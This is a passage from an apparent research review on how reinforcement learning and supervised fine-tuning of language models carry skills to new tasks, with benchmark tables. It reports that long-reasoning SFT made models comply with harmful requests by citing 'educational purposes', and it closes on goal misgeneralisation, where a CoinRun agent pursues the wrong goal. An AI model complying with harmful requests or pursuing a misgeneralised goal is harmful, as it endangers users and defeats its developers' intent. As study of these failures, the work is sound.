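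*Reasoning Gym* reports the most favourable results, with 13 gains and three small losses, but these cover only 16 of the 29 possible pairs of different training and test categories. The starting model also matters. Training on generated mathematics problems raised Qwen's score on the MATH competition problems by 9.7 points, but Llama's by only 1.1.

A way of working may also transfer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The model then also used code for problems in physics, chemistry and other subjects. It averaged 53% on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 39% for Qwen2.5-7B using the same kind of tool. The researchers started from a base model but compared the result with an instruct model, so this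 isn't a strict before-and-after comparison.

### Why familiar subjects gain more

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains why performance on mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while performance on logic, simulation and tables did not. Qwen2.5's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so the model already had much of the knowledge that tests in those domains require. RL on almost any domain could then teach it to use that knowledge more reliably.

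Suppose, for example, that a base model reasons step by step on half of all problems and answers hastily on the rest. RL on a third domain could then teach it to reason step by step every time.

| Test | Accuracy with careful reasoning | Accuracy with a hasty answer | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar puzzle | 3% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The model learns the same habit in both cases, but it gains 20 points in mathematics and only one on the puzzle. To raise the 3% figure, it would have to learn something about the puzzle itself, which requires practice on such puzzles.

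Some evidence supports this account. Cheng, Hao and colleagues point to experiments in which even random or wrong rewards improved Qwen models' performance in mathematics. Such rewards can hardly teach any mathematics, so they must bring out something already in the models. The effect was much weaker in other model families, which may have been pretrained differently.

Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model had a higher pass@1 than its base model, but the base model caught up at pass@64. This suggests that the base model could already find the solutions, only less often. On zebra puzzles, however, which were part of Guru's training data, RL expanded the range of problems that the models could solve at all.

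The main weakness of the familiarity explanation is that nobody measured how much of each domain was in Qwen2.5's earlier training data. Difficulty could also explain the results. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains improved scores more on easy tests than on hard ones such as AIME, and several of the logic and simulation tests were very hard for these models. Familiarity and difficulty are hard to separate because familiar tasks are easier for a model. Some transfer to logic puzzles does occur. In Li, Pan and colleagues' experiments, mathematics training raised scores on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars from 18% to 27% for the base model and from 10% to 25% for the instruct model.

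The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that a model trained mainly on harder mathematics problems scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% for one trained on the full range of difficulty. But it scored nine points lower on HumanEval, which tests coding.

Training on all six domains together matched or beat training on the tested domain alone, with little sign that the domains interfered with each other. For each tested domain, the mixture contained the same 3,000 problems used in the single-domain training plus 15,000 from the other five domains, so the result does not show that a developer can replace problems from one domain with problems from another. It does suggest including the domains that matter in the training data, much like the remedy for CLIP and drawings.

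### The same mathematics problems, two models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how strongly transfer depends on the starting model. They used RL to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, taken from Huan and colleagues' comparison of RL with supervised fine-tuning. Training lasted 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. The table shows some of the results.

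| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 21.0% → 23.6% | 24.4% → 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.4% → 47.3% | 38.1% → 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
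| CoQA (questions about a text) | 11.8% → 53.6% | 52.3% → 78.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |
| WildGuardTest (refusing harmful requests) | 74.0% → 66.3% | 77.1% → 75.9% |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. A few of these shifts were tiny. On a test of medical knowledge, for example, Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. But on tests of planning, tool use and common sense about time, each model's score moved by at least four points.

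Qwen was a base model, whereas Gemma had already had instruction training, so the difference between their results may not be due to model family. Qwen's jump on CoQA, from 12% to 54%, probably reflects learning to answer in the expected form. Gemma also improved much less in mathematics, so it may have learned less from this training.

A model can score lower after RL even when it still knows the correct answer. One ToolUse task asked for facts about axolotls. Before RL, Qwen made the correct tool call and stopped. After RL, it made the same call, then invented further exchanges and repeated the call, so the checker marked the answer wrong. The long, self-directed working that helps with mathematics problems interfered with a task that needed one precise action.

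Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen with 5,000 coding problems added to the mathematics. It scored 30.2% on CodeContests, compared with 23.6% for the version trained only on mathematics. It also did better at mathematics, scoring 46.2% on AIME 2024. But its scores on ToolUse and IFEval fell even further than those of the mathematics-only version.

Gains outside the training domain were also harder to predict. The researchers fitted curves to the Qwen models' scores from the first 200 steps and used them to predict scores up to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. A developer therefore cannot assume that gains in another domain will continue at the same rate.

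### Fewer strategies per question

To see how mathematics RL changed Qwen's answers, Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 responses to each of 240 mathematics, science and coding questions before and after the RL. A language model described the strategy in each response and grouped responses that used the same one. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

One coding question asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. Before RL, eight of 16 responses used binary search, which repeatedly halves a sorted list. Six compared all pairs, and two sorted the positions by value. After RL, all 16 responses used binary search.

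RL also produced some strategies that seem new. About 13% of the later responses used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses, so many of these strategies may have been rare before RL rather than absent.

A narrower set of strategies can raise Pass@1, the success rate in a single attempt, while lowering the number of problems a model solves in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one question 50% of the time and another 0.3% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average Pass@1 rises from 25% to 45%. With 1,024 attempts at each question, the base model almost always solves the first and has a 95% chance of solving the second, so its expected score is 98%. The model trained with RL solves only the first question,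 so its expected score is 50%.

The next table gives the measured results for mathematics RL. BoxNet is a puzzle from *Reasoning Gym*.

| Test | Qwen, Pass@1 | Qwen, Pass@1024 | Gemma, Pass@1 | Gemma, Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
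| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% | 39.0% → 38.6% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Many of the changes in Pass@1024 are weak evidence. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, and Qwen's changes on AIME come from four questions. On three of those four, the difference was between no correct response and at most three in 1,024. GPQA is a multiple-choice test, so a model that guessed at random would almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 1,024 attempts.

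BoxNet shows the clearest gain, since both models solved many more of its puzzles after RL. The clearest loss is on a single programming problem, which asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. One of its correct programs sorted the list first, which makes the calculation fast. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of the model's programs ran out of time, a drop too large to be explained by chance.

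### A theorem about surviving strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these shifts with a model that answers a problem by picking a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. RL on the training problems makes the strategies that solve them more likely. Because the model represents different problems with shared features, this change also affects which strategies it picks for new problems.

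For a new problem x′, let c(x′, xᵢ) be the overlap between its features and those of training problem xᵢ. The training support for a strategy z is

support(z) = Σᵢ c(x′, xᵢ) × (1 if z can solve xᵢ, otherwise 0)

Let S be the set of strategies that share the highest support, and let π₀(z) be the probability that the base model picks z for the new problem. The theorem states that RL ends with

π_RL(z) = π₀(z) / π₀(S) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise

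where π₀(S) is the total probability of the strategies in S. RL thus removes every strategy outside S and keeps the base model's relative preferences among the rest.

For example, a model might have three strategies: deriving a formula, working backwards from the goal, and trying every case. It has one training problem, which overlaps with the new problems by 0.5. Either of the first two strategies would solve the training problem, but trying every case would take too long.

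| Strategy | Before RL | Training support | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derive a formula | 30% | 0.5 | 75% |
| Work backwards | 10% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Try every case | 60% | 0 | 0% |

The formula is three times as likely as working backwards both before and after RL. Suppose the model faces two new tasks with these same starting probabilities, and always succeeds if it picks a strategy that works. One is a physics problem that can only be solved with a formula, so RL raises the model's success rate from 30% to 75%. The other is a small scheduling puzzle that can only be solved by trying every case, so RL lowers the success rate from 60% to zero. More attempts at the puzzle would not help, because the model never picks that strategy after RL.

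The outcome is sensitive to the training data. If the developers added a second training problem that only the formula could solve, the formula alone would have the highest support. Working backwards would then disappear too, even though it solved half of the training problems.

A fall to exactly zero requires unlimited training. Before that, the factor by which each strategy's probability has changed on the training problem carries over to the new one, raised to the power of the overlap. Suppose training has moved the three probabilities on the training problem from 30%, 10% and 60% to 60%, 20% and 20%. With an overlap of 0.5, the probability of using the formula on the new tasks would be about 47%, and that of trying every case 38%. Success would rise by 17 points on the physics problem and fall by 22 on the scheduling puzzle. These changes are much closer in size to those in the experiments.

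The theorem also explains why similarity between domains isn't enough to predict transfer. If the overlap is large, training strongly affects the new task, but the effect is harmful if that task needs a different strategy. Two base models with different initial preferences can also respond to the same training in opposite ways, as Qwen and Gemma did. With many attempts, the result depends mainly on rare successes. Pass@1024 rises if RL makes a strategy with a success rate far below one in 1,024 much more common, and falls if RL removes strategies that used to succeed more than once in 1,024 attempts.

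The assumptions are strong, though. The features never change during training, and no two training problems share any. Training also includes a vanishingly small penalty for moving away from the base model. Without that penalty, RL would keep only the working strategy that the base model already preferred, which in the example is the formula.

More importantly, the theorem assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot show that RL never creates new ones. It shows only that reweighting old strategies could produce all the observed patterns, including higher Pass@1024. Nobody has measured the overlaps in Qwen or Gemma, so the account explains the shifts after the fact but has not yet predicted any.

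### Longer coding tasks

Many developers now train models on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by running commands and editing files. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 such tasks. The model had to change an existing program in 1,000 of them and produce some result using a command line in the other 700. The reward was the share of hidden checks that the work passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke something that had worked before.

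They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. Some used a different harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs its commands).

| Benchmark | Difference from the training tasks | Score | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% → 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new harness | 67.4% → 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
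| DeepSWE | Larger additions to programs | 31.0% → 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% → 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% → 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new harness | 5.0% → 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The model improved on benchmarks that appeared after the researchers had collected the training tasks, so it cannot have gained by training on the benchmark questions. All the results come from one training run, and the researchers work at Surge AI, the company that supplied the tasks.

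These six benchmarks are fairly close to the training tasks. All consist mostly of software work and reward a model for meeting a detailed specification, which hidden tests check. Terminal-Bench 3 has tasks from science, hardware and media, but the model still solves them by typing commands. SWE-Marathon is the furthest from the training tasks because its projects are much longer than anything in training, and the trained model solved four more of its 20 tasks. The experiment shows transfer to new benchmarks, harnesses and task lengths within one domain. It did not test law, medicine or conversation, so it cannot show whether the training helped or harmed performance in those areas.

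Mehta and colleagues argue that the model learned to finish its work instead of learning new facts about programming. Before RL, its median failed attempt on DeepSWE already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, the model met nearly all of 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After RL, it met all 20.

Small improvements in care can have large effects on tasks with many requirements. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it completes the task 36% of the time. If it meets each one 98% of the time, it completes the task 67% of the time.

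The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is selective. The researchers mainly read attempts at tasks that the model failed before RL and passed afterwards, so its later work was bound to look better. They also cite their earlier experiment on transfer between less similar tasks, in which training on long office tasks that included no software engineering raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%. Checking its own work carefully would help a model in both settings.

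### Uneven abilities in frontier models

Most of the controlled experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The public evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 consists mainly of scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

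Overall progress was fast. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The gap between 79% and 25% does not by itself show a failure of transfer, even though both tasks belong to the same kind of work, because the second task may be harder. A person equally well trained in two tasks will also succeed more often at the easier one. Measuring transfer would require knowing how the success rate on each task changed when OpenAI trained its models on the other.

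Other evidence seems to suggest broad transfer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, with one number for each model's capability and one for each benchmark's difficulty. This scale is useful because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If a single number summarises a model's scores in mathematics, coding and science, it may seem that training in one subject improves all three.

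That does not follow, because developers give each new model more training in every domain. The invented example below assumes no transfer. Every domain starts at 30%, and a unit of training on one domain adds ten points to its score and nothing to the others.

| Model | Training units (mathematics, code, law) | Mathematics | Code | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 1 | 40% | 50% | 40% |
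| Second | 2, 3, 2 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Third | 4, 5, 3 | 70% | 80% | 60% |

Across the three models, the correlation between any two domains is at least 0.98, so a single number per model would summarise its scores well. A single number would not work for a fourth model with ten times the training in mathematics and none in law. Pretrained model size is another common cause of the correlation, since larger models tend to score higher in every domain.

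The correlations do not rule out transfer either, because the scores would also rise together if mathematics training improved performance in law. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to train copies of the same model with and without the mathematics problems, keep the rest of the training the same, and compare their scores in law.

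## Whether reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning

A developer can train a model on a set of mathematics problems with either RL or SFT, and many researchers believe that RL generalises better. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which gave this belief its slogan, compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task.

### New card values and new commands

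In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13, a rule given in the prompt. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through a city and picks each action from a list. The list has compass directions such as "north" in training and relative ones such as "left" in the test.

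Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The SFT examples were expert answers without long reasoning. During RL, the model could revise an answer that a checker had rejected.

| OOD test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
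| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation from text, new commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation from images, new commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation from images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

Every score fell after SFT and rose after RL. But with new card values, RL gained only three or four points, and most of the gap between the two methods comes from SFT's decline. The new cities had only 18 routes, so the last row represents 3 completed routes before either method, 2 after SFT and 14 after RL.

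RL also depended on an initial round of SFT. Without it, every RL run on the card game failed, because the base model gave rambling responses in which the checker could not find an answer to reward. RL could not fix a model that SFT had already overfitted. The experiment therefore compares SFT alone with SFT followed by RL.

The training data were underspecified because a king always counted as 10, so a model could learn either "a king is 10" or "a king is worth what the prompt says". RL training used the same single rule, so underspecification alone does not explain why the two methods differed.

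### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took the question to ordinary benchmarks. They divided 12 tests into mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medicine) and non-reasoning tasks, such as following instructions or answering questions about a text. For each group g, they averaged the relative gains:

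ΔR_g = average over the tests in g of (score after training − score before) / score before

The Transferability Index (TI) compares this with the gain in mathematics:

TI_g = 100 × ΔR_g / ΔR_math

If a model's mathematics scores rise by 50% on average and its other reasoning scores by 10%, its index for other reasoning is 20. A negative index means the other scores fell while the mathematics scores rose.

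In an audit of released models, all nine SFT models had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, while five of six RL models had a positive one. But all the RL models started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, which have more instruction-following skill to lose.

Relative gains also exaggerate changes in very low scores. The highest non-reasoning index, 104.5, belongs to a small RL model whose score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on one test and from 1.1% to 2.1% on another. Its scores on the other two non-reasoning tests fell.

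Huan and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, either with RL or with SFT on correct solutions generated by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The SFT column shows the version trained on solutions with long reasoning.

| Test | Base | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
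| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| CoQA (questions about a text) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7% | 38.2% | 74.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

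RL improved every score, while SFT lowered all four in the non-reasoning group, where the index is 29 for RL and −41 for SFT. For the other reasoning group, the formula gives about 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, although the paper prints 79.6 and 68.6. ACPBench accounts for most of both calculated figures because the base model scored so low on it. On the other three tests in that group, the average relative gain was 26% for RL and almost zero for SFT.

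### Training on the model's own outputs

The usual explanation is that RL changes a model less because it trains on text the model already produces. Suppose a base model solves a problem correctly in its own style 50% of the time, gets it wrong 49.9% of the time, and writes a correct solution in a teacher's style 0.1% of the time. RL can reach perfect accuracy by doubling the probability of the model's own correct solutions, while SFT on the teacher's solutions has to multiply the probability of the teacher's style by 1,000. Both models end up always right, but their KL divergence from the base model, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for RL and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 for SFT.

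In this example, RL reweights strategies in the way the theorem about surviving strategies describes. SFT changes the model more, which may also disturb abilities that the training data do not exercise, much as full fine-tuning distorted image features.

On an instruction-following test, Huan and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the base model of 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without long reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email. The RL model wrote it, while an SFT model generated thousands of tokens about the format and never produced the email.

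Distance cannot fully explain the difference, however. Huan and colleagues also measured how far the models' internal representations had shifted on non-reasoning tasks. The shift was almost the same for RL (36.9) and SFT with long reasoning (38.2), yet the average scores were 53.2% for RL and 21.1% for SFT.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage to which problems it trains on. GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all attempts succeed or all fail. A group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 50%, but only 8% of the time if it is 1%. RL therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on whatever solutions it is given. If this is right, filtering the SFT data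 in the same way should narrow the gap.

### Instructions that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The models learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right". When the prompt replaced these words with the numbers 1 to 4, models trained by SFT on bare answers ended up solving almost no puzzles.

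The researchers built a fake version of the test to find out whether the models had lost the skill or were ignoring the instruction. Its prompt asked for numbers, but the scorer accepted only the old words. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 98% on the original puzzles, so it could still solve them but was ignoring the new instruction. The instruction had been the same in every training example, so ignoring it was a shortcut that did not hurt performance in training.

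Lin and colleagues tried adding written reasoning to the data and varying the instructions, for instance by giving face cards different values in different examples. The table shows the card game results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the last column, the prompt gives new values for the face cards, but the scorer still counts them as 10.

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards | Fake test |
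|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 68% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 18% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% | 23% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 92% | 87% | 76% | 37% | 0% |

Varied prompts largely solved the problem when face cards were worth 5, but hardly helped under the rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, in which jacks, queens and kings were worth 11, 12 and 13. That rule changes the instruction and also introduces numbers above 10, which the original training examples never contained. The models needed written reasoning to handle the unfamiliar numbers.

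SFT with both changes beat RL on every version except the one with five cards. Lin and colleagues chose each model's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests, including the OOD ones, so a developer without such tests might do worse. The reasoning examples also came from a model that the researchers had trained with RL on the same tasks.

One possible explanation for why SFT generalises worse is that it moves the model further from the base model. Penalising this movement improved SFT's results on new instructions, but less than varied prompts did.

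### Longer training and better solutions

Long reasoning is harder to imitate than a bare answer. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, argue that some earlier comparisons judged SFT too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, which Huan and colleagues had also used, on 20,480 correct solutions by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, mathematics improved but instruction following declined. Over eight passes, most scores outside mathematics dipped and then rose above those of the base model. Answers first became much longer, as the model explored unproductive paths, and then shorter again.

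The table shows results after eight passes through different datasets. Countdown is a simple arithmetic game.

| Training data | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.5% | 44.1% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, long reasoning removed | 40.3% | 48.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
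| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 20.4% | 38.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 43.8% | 53.0% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

SFT on good solutions added 18 points in coding and 19 in science. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, RL added 11 and 15 points on the same two tests. The SFT gains are hard to reconcile with the view that SFT only memorises, though they do not show that SFT is better than RL, because the training problems and test settings differed. Countdown contains no science or programming, so the gains from it suggest that the model learned habits such as checking its work and backtracking.

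After long-reasoning SFT, weaker models tended to copy the length of the solutions but not their useful habits, and a second model, InternLM2.5-20B, still followed instructions less well than before. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve "educational purposes". Training for 16 passes over the data at a higher, constant learning rate eventually lowered scores even in mathematics.

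### Matching the data

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that RL usually sees far more text than SFT does. In their experiment, RL made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, while a typical SFT dataset would have one solution per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL and then built SFT datasets that matched the RL run in four ways:

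1. By prompts: one correct solution for each problem for which they could obtain one, about 15,000 in all.
2. By solvable prompts: one correct solution for each problem that the model had solved at least once during RL, about 10,000.
3. By correct rollouts: as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,600.
4. By total rollouts: the same correct solutions plus about 98,600 wrong ones, or about 138,000 in all.

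The solutions came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the finished RL model. Performance on 12 tests outside mathematics was better with the second dataset than with the first, although the second was smaller. This fits the idea that RL benefits from skipping problems that are too hard. Matching the correct rollouts brought SFT's performance close to RL's, and adding the wrong ones made it perform about as well as RL. SFT imitated the wrong solutions in full, but two language models rated the intermediate steps as mostly sound in 82% to 91% of a sample of these solutions.

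The next table gives average scores on the 12 tests after training on the largest datasets. Hou and colleagues repeated this experiment with a second base model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 43.8 | 42.5 |
| SFT, solutions from the RL model | 43.7 | 42.1 |
| SFT, best mixture of both sources | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 36.7 | 39.7 |

The best SFT mixture for Qwen2.5-7B had 90% of its solutions from the RL model and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but their results support a tie. SFT's lead of 0.6 points is about one standard error, and that error does not include variation between training runs. They also picked the best of several mixtures by its score on the same tests.

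When Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of solutions while keeping the amount of computation roughly fixed, general reasoning declined. But in a similar test, Ren and colleagues had found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000. The source of the data may explain the difference. Solutions from an RL-trained copy of the same model are easy to imitate, so variety matters more, while long solutions from another model take repetition to learn.

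Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they include rare solution methods. Removing rollouts that used these methods made the trained model use them less on new tasks. But even when those rollouts were kept, only 108 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a test of about 12,000 questions, used a rare method, so such answers can directly account for little of the improvement.

### Answers that the scorer cannot read

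Some of these scores are too low to measure ability. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after RL and 1.1% after SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem. The 1.1% score is far below chance, most likely because the scoring program could not find an answer in the expected form.

Training that teaches a model only the answer format can look like a large gain in reasoning, because a score is the share of answers that the grading program can read, multiplied by the accuracy of those answers. If two models would each choose the right option 46% of the time, but the program can read 20% of one model's answers and 99% of the other's, they score 9.2% and 45.5%.

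Hou and colleagues' results for individual tests show how much this could matter. The table covers the smaller datasets, with one solution per problem. The last column leaves out MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+. The model trained on Qwen3-14B solutions scored about 1% on both.

| Model | Average of 12 tests | Average without the two MMLU-Pro tests |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
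| SFT, solutions from the RL model | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT, 70% RL model and 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT, solutions from Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 41.7 |

RL's lead over the 70/30 mixture falls from 3.7 points to 0.2, and its lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B solutions falls from 8.9 to 3.0. Most of RL's remaining gain over the base model comes from two other tests with low initial scores, ACPBench (23% to 50%) and BIG-Bench Hard (11% to 43%).

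The same problem affects Huan and colleagues' comparison. They also tested the released Qwen3-14B, which scored 5.5% on HaluEval with a long reasoning stage and 70.7% without it. Both scores come from the same model, so forgetting cannot explain the difference. Ren and colleagues measured 72.8% on HaluEval after SFT with long reasoning, where Huan and colleagues had measured 2.3%. On ACPBench, Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured 54.3% for the base model that scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' tests, so most of the apparent gain in planning probably reflects the test setup.

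Neither Huan and colleagues nor Hou and colleagues report how many answers their scorers failed to read. Lin and colleagues made the most direct check. Besides using the fake tests, they tracked how often an answer obeyed the current instruction, whether or not it was correct. This share fell sharply during SFT with fixed prompts, as the success rate dropped.

A model that stops following requested formats is less useful to users, and IFEval measures that loss directly. But adding a few varied instructions to the training data may fix the problem, whereas a real loss of reasoning ability would be harder to repair.

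### What remains of the claim

When researchers match the number of rollouts and choose suitable solutions, SFT generalises about as well as RL, so imitation does not inevitably lead to memorisation. The evidence still supports the weaker claim that RL generalises well under a wider range of conditions. RL did so in the card game with a single fixed prompt, and it needs no worked solutions from another model.

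The source of the solutions still matters. With equal numbers of rollouts, SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions trailed RL by 7.1 points on one base model and 2.8 on the other. Formatting may explain part of this gap. Longer training might close more of it, because Hou and colleagues made only one pass through the data. Ren and colleagues found that one pass is too little training when the solutions are long and come from another model.

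SFT matched RL only when at least half of its training solutions came from a model already trained with RL. This result separates the effect of the training objective from that of the data, but someone still has to run RL first to produce the solutions. SFT can then pass on much of the benefit to another copy of the base model.

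## How learned goals and behaviour carry over to new situations

The comparisons of RL and SFT mostly measured whether a skill carries over, but what a model uses that skill for can change separately. Under a distribution shift, an agent may remain as competent as before but pursue the wrong goal. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task may also change its behaviour in unrelated conversations.

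### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a simple video game, to demonstrate the first problem. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. The training levels varied in layout, so the agent could not memorise a sequence of moves, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach.

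The trained agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still dealing competently with the obstacles. The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. But on every training level, running to the right had earned the same reward as seeking the coin, so the goal was underspecified. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, and it differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

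The agent's success rate makes the problem look smaller than it is. In a later run of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels, and it got the moved coin about 59% of the time. A baseline agent managed 55.5%, because an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way through a level. The trained agent may have gained the extra 3.6 points only by being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

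When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the test, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

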